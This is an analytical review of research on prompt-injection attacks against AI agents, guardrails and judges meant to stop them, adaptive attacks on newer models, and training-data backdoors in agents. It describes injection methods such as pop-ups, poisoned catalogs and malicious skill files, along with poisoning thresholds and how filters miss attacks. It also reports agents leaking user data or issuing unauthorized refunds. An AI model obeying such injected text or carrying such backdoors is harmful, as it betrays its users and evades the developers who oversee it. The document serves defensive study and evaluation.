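Against Claude in the shop, the banner and the pop-up together succeeded more often than the sum of their separate rates, 83.3%. The combination must therefore have worked in many cases where neither attack would have worked alone. One possible reason is that both texts order the agent to report to some authority, so each makes the other look more genuine, but the researchers didn't test this.

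GPT-4o mini shows a smaller gain in the shop, and the other four results show none. The Reddit tests left little room for a gain because pop-ups alone already succeeded about 90% of the time or more. With one clear gain and one possible gain in six results, "often" is too strong.

The τ-bench results provide less support than they seem to. The attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 34.8% with the poisoned catalog to 70.8% with both attacks, while the rate against Claude barely moved, from 39.1% to 39.5%. But the researchers left out runs that did not meet the conditions for triggering both attacks. Judging by the error margins, fewer than half of the 345 retail runs remained, so the rates for one attack and for both describe different sets of tasks. The tables also give no retail rate for the dishonest customer alone, so we cannot calculate what independent attacks would have achieved.

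Boisvert and colleagues also sorted the retail runs by type of task. The data leak and the unauthorized refund more often both succeeded when customers wanted to cancel an order, and more often both failed when they wanted to return a product. The researchers suggest that each attack makes the other more likely to succeed during cancellations and less likely during returns. A simpler explanation is that both attacks are easier during cancellations and harder during returns. Telling these explanations apart would require running each attack alone on the same tasks.

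### The GPT-4o judge

GPT-4o acting as a judge was the more successful of the two guardrails. It was instructed to look for content designed to confuse, manipulate or deceive an AI agent, and to answer yes or no. On WebArena it reduced attack success to 0% for every model and every attack. Task success under attack also fell to 0% because of the rule about aborting.

In the runs without attacks, adding the judge lowered task success by less than five points in five of six cases and left it unchanged in the sixth. The judge therefore detected the attacks and raised few false alarms.

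As a judge, GPT-4o was good at spotting the same text that it obeyed when it was running the agent. Models of that period could apparently recognize an injection when that was their only job, even if they missed it in the middle of a task. The attacks were also easy to spot. The pop-up addressed "agents and digital assistants" in capital letters and was not written to get past a judge, so a score of 0% against it is little evidence of how well the judge would stop an attacker who knew it was there.

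The judge did less well in customer service, where attacks can look like ordinary business:

| Test | Model | Attack success, without → with judge (%) | Task success without an attack, without → with judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, dishonest customer | GPT-4o | 29.3 → 22.7 | 47.3 → 33.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 → 0.7 | 44.0 → 43.3 |
| Retail, poisoned catalog | GPT-4o | 34.8 → 8.7 | 51.3 → 48.1 |
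| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1 → 11.3 | 67.2 → 66.1 |
| Retail, both | GPT-4o | 70.8 → 28.2 | 43.4 → 48.8 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5 → 20.6 | 64.1 → 63.2 |

In the airline test, the judge prevented less than a quarter of the attacks on GPT-4o that would otherwise have succeeded, while the agent's task success without an attack fell by 14 points. Claude's task success barely fell in the same setting, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The judge was much more useful against the poisoned catalog, where it prevented about three quarters of the leaks from each agent.

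The GPT-4o retail figures here come from the preprint's appendix because the main table mistakenly shows GPT-4o mini's results in the two rows for GPT-4o with the judge. Those rows show the judge cutting the success rate of catalog attacks on GPT-4o to 2.0% and the model's normal task success to 15.9%. The correct figures are 8.7% and 48.1%, so the judge was less effective against the attacks than the main table shows, but it also reduced normal task success much less. The project page repeats the error.

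### Llama Guard

Llama Guard did badly, flagging none of the attacks on τ-bench, but the test was narrow. The researchers had set it to flag only code interpreter abuse, to balance usability and security. A false notice about company policy or a request for an undeserved certificate doesn't obviously belong in that category. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard wasn't designed to handle indirect prompt injection, which seems right.

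The web results are less uniform. Llama Guard made little difference on the Reddit clone, but in the shop the combined attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 69.3% for GPT-4o and from 86.5% to 67.7% for GPT-4o mini. For Claude it fell by less than two points. The researchers describe Llama Guard as largely ineffective and don't discuss the drops for the two GPT models, which are too large to be chance.

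The DoomArena abstract extends the result to guardrail models in general, which "seem to fail". The experiments cover only one such model, with 13 of its 14 categories switched off, and no model trained to detect prompt injection.

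## Newer agents and poisoned training data since October 2025

In 2025, the GPT-4o judge blocked web attacks by halting the agent, which left the user's task unfinished. Two later projects used DoomArena to test defenses that remove the attacker's text and let the agent continue. Other researchers attacked newer models with their own tests, and Boisvert and his colleagues turned to studying attackers who tamper with an agent's training.

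### Removing the attack from what the agent reads

In *FocusAgent* (October 2025), Imene Kerboua, Boisvert and others put a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, between the web page and the agent. The small model receives the user's goal and the page's accessibility tree with numbered lines, and picks the lines that look useful for the next step. The agent receives only those lines and a note of how many are missing. This cuts the trees by about half, which saves money. It should also remove most injections, because an injected instruction, such as an order to report to a "security desk", is unrelated to the user's goal.

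The researchers tested this on the 114 Reddit tasks from 2025, with DoomArena's banners and pop-ups. Their secure version also warns the agent about attacks, so they tested the warning alone as well:

| Model and defense | Task success, no attack (%) | Banner: attack success (%) | Banner: task success (%) | Pop-up: attack success (%) | Pop-up: task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 51.8 | 32.4 | 34.8 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
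| GPT-4.1, warning | 50.9 | 32.1 | 39.2 | 73.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1, warning and trimming | 51.8 | 0.9 | 42.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none | 61.4 | 10.5 | 55.2 | 81.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, warning | 58.8 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, warning and trimming | 61.4 | 2.6 | 51.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Trimming works against banners, where the judge failed. GPT-4.1 almost never obeys the banner and still completes 42.1% of its tasks. Trimming also protects the user from pop-up attacks, but the pop-ups still disrupt the agent's work. The pop-up covers the page until someone closes it, and its close button contains the injected text. The small model therefore removes the button along with the attack, and the agent spends the rest of the run trying to click on things behind the pop-up.

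The warning alone cut the success rate of both attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero, so Claude didn't need the trimming. Under the pop-up attack, it completed ten times as many tasks with only the warning as it did with trimming, presumably because it could still see the button. The argument for trimming depends on models that ignore warnings, such as GPT-4.1.

The researchers also wrote a harder banner that replaced the user's goal with a similar one, so that the injected text would look relevant. It hijacked GPT-4.1 in 66.4% of tasks without a defense and 0.9% with trimming.

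### Measuring what drives an action

In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) ran DoomArena's 115 retail tasks on a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The attacker is a language model that reads the conversation between customer and agent and plants matching instructions in the product catalog. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham is an author of both DoomArena and *CausalArmor*.

| Defense | Attack success (%) | Task success, no attack (%) | Running time, no attack |
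|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 73.6 | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.7 | 65.0 | 1.06 |
| PIGuard | 5.6 | 55.1 | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.7 | 71.0 | 1.38 |

The attack success rate without defenses is more than double the poisoned catalog's success rate against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. A newer model was clearly not safe by default, but the attacks may differ, so the comparison doesn't show that models have become easier to fool.

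PIGuard is a classifier trained to detect prompt injections, the kind of guardrail the 2025 tests lacked. It stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also removed so much harmless text that the agent failed a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. CausalArmor and PIGuard have similar attack success rates, so CausalArmor's advantage is almost entirely that it lets the agent complete more tasks.

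CausalArmor relies on the idea that an honest action should follow mainly from the user's request. When the agent is about to do something with consequences, such as sending data, a smaller model estimates how likely that action is given everything the agent has read. It then repeats the estimate with one piece of text removed at a time. For a proposed action *Y*, a context *C* and a piece of text *X*, the influence of *X* is:

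log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

The software divides this by the length of *Y*, so that long commands don't get inflated scores. If some outside text has more influence than the user's request, another model strips the instructions out of that text. The software also blanks the agent's reasoning from that point on, since it may repeat the attacker's idea. The agent then chooses again.

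Kim and colleagues prove that the chance of a successful attack falls exponentially under certain assumptions. One of these is that the cleaning has already removed the malicious text's advantage, so the proof assumes most of what a buyer would want to know. The experiment is better evidence, but the main DoomArena comparison leaves out task success under attack, which was the weak point of the earlier defenses. CausalArmor also slowed normal runs by 38%, more than either alternative did. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method could design around it, and they recommend it as one layer of defense among several.

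### Did newer models become resistant?

Two results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Nicholas Saban tried handwritten attacks on browser agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 multi-step trials succeeded, which puts the true success rate for such attacks below about 2.6%. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues attacked Claude Opus 4.6 on 50 tasks and succeeded in 25.

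Saban's count of zero excludes a bank task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. Including that task raises the count to 2 of 158, which is still very low. The agents resisted the attacks even when their instructions encouraged them to follow notices on the page. Some trials are weaker evidence than others, though. In one set of 20 attacks on GPT-5.4, the agent could do the underlying task in only 10.

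The tests differ in more than the model. Liao and colleagues chose their 50 tasks because earlier agents had done worst on them, so the 50% attack success rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. Their attacks also fit the user's task closely. For example, a user might ask the agent to install software by following a forum post, where the attacker's comment mixes a harmful command with real installation steps. The agent is supposed to take instructions from that page, so it has to judge which of them are legitimate. It also controls a whole computer, where one bad command can do damage. Opus 4.6 recognized the injection in half of the tasks and carried it out in the other half. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, fell for 38 of 46 injections.

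Saban suggests that earlier papers reported high rates largely because their attack text was optimized by software, and that handwritten text can't match it. That can't explain the Opus 4.6 result, because the *RedTeamCUA* attacks follow a simple handwritten template. In his second experiment, Saban gave the same two models malicious "skill files", documents of instructions that coding agents load before they start work. The best handwritten attack succeeded in 40 of 40 trials on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. A better explanation seems to be that developers have trained these models well against suspicious text on web pages, but much less well against bad instructions in places where agents expect instructions. Jain and colleagues likewise found that overall scores hide weaknesses in particular scenarios.

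In *BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with injections taken mostly from real websites, where a deployed browser agent had come across them. Unchanged, these succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model, which fits Saban's near-zero result. The researchers then had an automated attacker study how the agent had responded to each failed injection and rewrite it, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and 95.4% against Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model.

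Sixty-four attempts with detailed feedback is generous, though an attacker who can run the same agent privately could have something similar. Many of the successes only changed the agent's answer. When the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, the success rate was 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5.

Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 could detect injections, but did not run the adaptive attack on them. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall accuracy score of the general models, but it flagged about one in seven harmless pages. Opus 5.5 flagged about one in 25 harmless pages but missed more attacks.

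Models can also still follow injections that they are able to detect, as GPT-4o did in 2025. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked separately.

### Backdoors

All of these attacks happen while the agent is working. An attacker can also start earlier by training a backdoor into the model, so that the agent behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Unlike a prompt injection, the trigger can be a bland paragraph that contains no instruction, because the model has already learned what to do in response.

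Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied how an attacker could get a backdoor into an AI agent. Boisvert and colleagues presented the work at ACM CAIS 2026, a computing conference, in May. Developers often train agents on traces, the recordings of pages and actions that WorkArena++ could produce in bulk. A common method is to let a strong "teacher" model browse unsupervised and then train a cheaper "student" on what it did. The researchers consider three threat models:

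- **Direct poisoning:** the attacker supplies some of the traces that the developer trains on.
- **A backdoored base model:** the attacker publishes a useful model with a backdoor, and the developer downloads it and trains it further.
- **Environment poisoning:** the attacker controls only a website or tool that the teacher visits. An injection there makes the teacher misbehave, and the misbehavior ends up in the traces.

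In each case the main goal is to make the agent send the user's private information to the attacker. An attack counts as successful only if the agent makes the call that transmits the information, which is a stricter standard than in DoomArena's 2025 web tests. The web agents could make such calls because the researchers had added them to the available actions. An attacker would need a different backdoor for an agent that cannot send data out.

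### How little poison it takes

Direct poisoning needed few examples. On τ-bench, with about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 produced a rate of 97%. On WebArena, with about 45,000 examples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned ones that had any effect, and 454 produced a success rate of 99%. A developer who checks a few dozen traces by hand could easily miss a backdoor at these levels.

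Most of the tested models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but larger ones were no less vulnerable. On τ-bench, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It succeeded 47% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter version.

Normal performance does not reveal the backdoor either. In the paper, poisoned agents match the performance of agents trained on clean data, so a developer choosing between the two would have no reason to prefer the poisoned one. In their ServiceNow post about the work, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin argue that a developer might prefer the compromised agent because its performance improves, but it improves only in comparison with the model before training.

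In a second malicious behavior, the backdoor sent the agent to the attacker's website instead of leaking data in the background. This attack succeeded 69% of the time, but it was much easier to notice because the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

### Clean training doesn't remove the backdoor

To test the second threat model, Boisvert and colleagues further trained backdoored agents on clean data. Even after thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-bench and at 100% on WebArena. These backdoors were unusually strong because between a quarter and a half of the original training data had been poisoned. Backdoors planted with a smaller share of poisoned data might fade faster.

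A further experiment partly addresses this objection. It started with an agent trained on 5% poisoned data, then used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for completing clean tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent never lost reward for obeying it.

### Poisoning through websites

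Environment poisoning is the paper's most original contribution. The researchers used DoomArena to insert an injection into pages that the teacher visited. Other models then labeled the traces and discarded the poor ones, but 1,242 poisoned examples remained in a set of about 54,000. After training on this set, the student leaked data in 91.7% of WebArena tasks. On τ-bench, where the attacker controlled a tool, the rate was 100%.

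The trigger in these tests is the injection itself, so the attack might simply be prompt injection. To check, Boisvert and colleagues tried the same injection on the model without the poisoned training. It succeeded 17% of the time on τ-bench and 41% on WebArena, so the training made a large difference. Some of that difference could come from the student getting better at using tools and web pages in general, since the untrained model completed only 0.6% of the WebArena tasks. The right comparison would be a student trained on clean traces. Still, general improvement seems unlikely to explain the rise from 17% to 100% on τ-bench.

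The attack also requires the agent to come across the same text twice, once during data collection and again after deployment. This is plausible for a popular website or a widely used tool but much less so for an obscure page.

### What the guardrails caught

The researchers ran four guardrail models over the training data to see whether a careful developer could have filtered out the poison. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples detected, then the share of clean examples flagged by mistake:

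| Guardrail | Direct, WebArena (%) | Direct, τ-bench (%) | Environment, WebArena (%) | Environment, τ-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

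Most of these defenses performed poorly. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-bench examples because customer service involves addresses and card numbers, which it treats as suspicious. With guardrails that monitored the finished agent at work, attacks still succeeded at least 85% of the time. Another defense, which looks for unusual patterns in the changes training made inside the model, caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena tasks.

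AprielGuard is an exception to the abstract's statement that the safeguards "fail". It caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues reply that about 370 poisoned examples would remain, more than the 225 that had some effect in the direct attack. But the attack only began to work at 225, and a developer whose filter flagged more than 800 examples would presumably investigate where they came from rather than just delete them.

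### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

In August 2026, Huang, Puri and colleagues, including Boisvert, reported a more hopeful result in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. A developer who suspects a backdoor can't train it away directly without knowing its trigger. The researchers instead planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the agent to behave normally when that trigger appeared. They hoped this would also remove the unknown backdoor.

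Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor. The second step removed nearly all of those that remained. In 35 of the 40 runs of this step covered by the detailed results, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time afterward.

Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors at once. The first step then erased only about 36% of them. But when the researchers assumed the defender knew one of the original triggers, removing that backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others.

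This is consistent with the earlier finding that backdoors survive clean training, because planting and removing a second backdoor is a different kind of training. But all the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, and one test environment. Huang and colleagues could also check whether the treatment had worked because they knew the original trigger. A developer defending a real model wouldn't know it and would have trouble checking.

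### What the researchers ask for

In the ServiceNow post, Boisvert and colleagues call for better ways to verify training data, safer fine-tuning methods, and guardrails that take context into account. In their view, existing guardrails fail because agents normally send data to servers, and doing so is malicious only when the user didn't want it. A filter that examines one action at a time can't distinguish the two cases. They want defenses that follow an agent's behavior over time, and mention ServiceNow's own work on firewalls between agents and their tools.

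These are mostly requests for new research rather than steps a developer could take immediately. CausalArmor partly addresses the third, since it compares an action with what the user asked for. But it would probably miss a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. The small model that measures influence is separate from the agent and wouldn't share its backdoor, so nothing would lead it to link the trigger to the malicious action.
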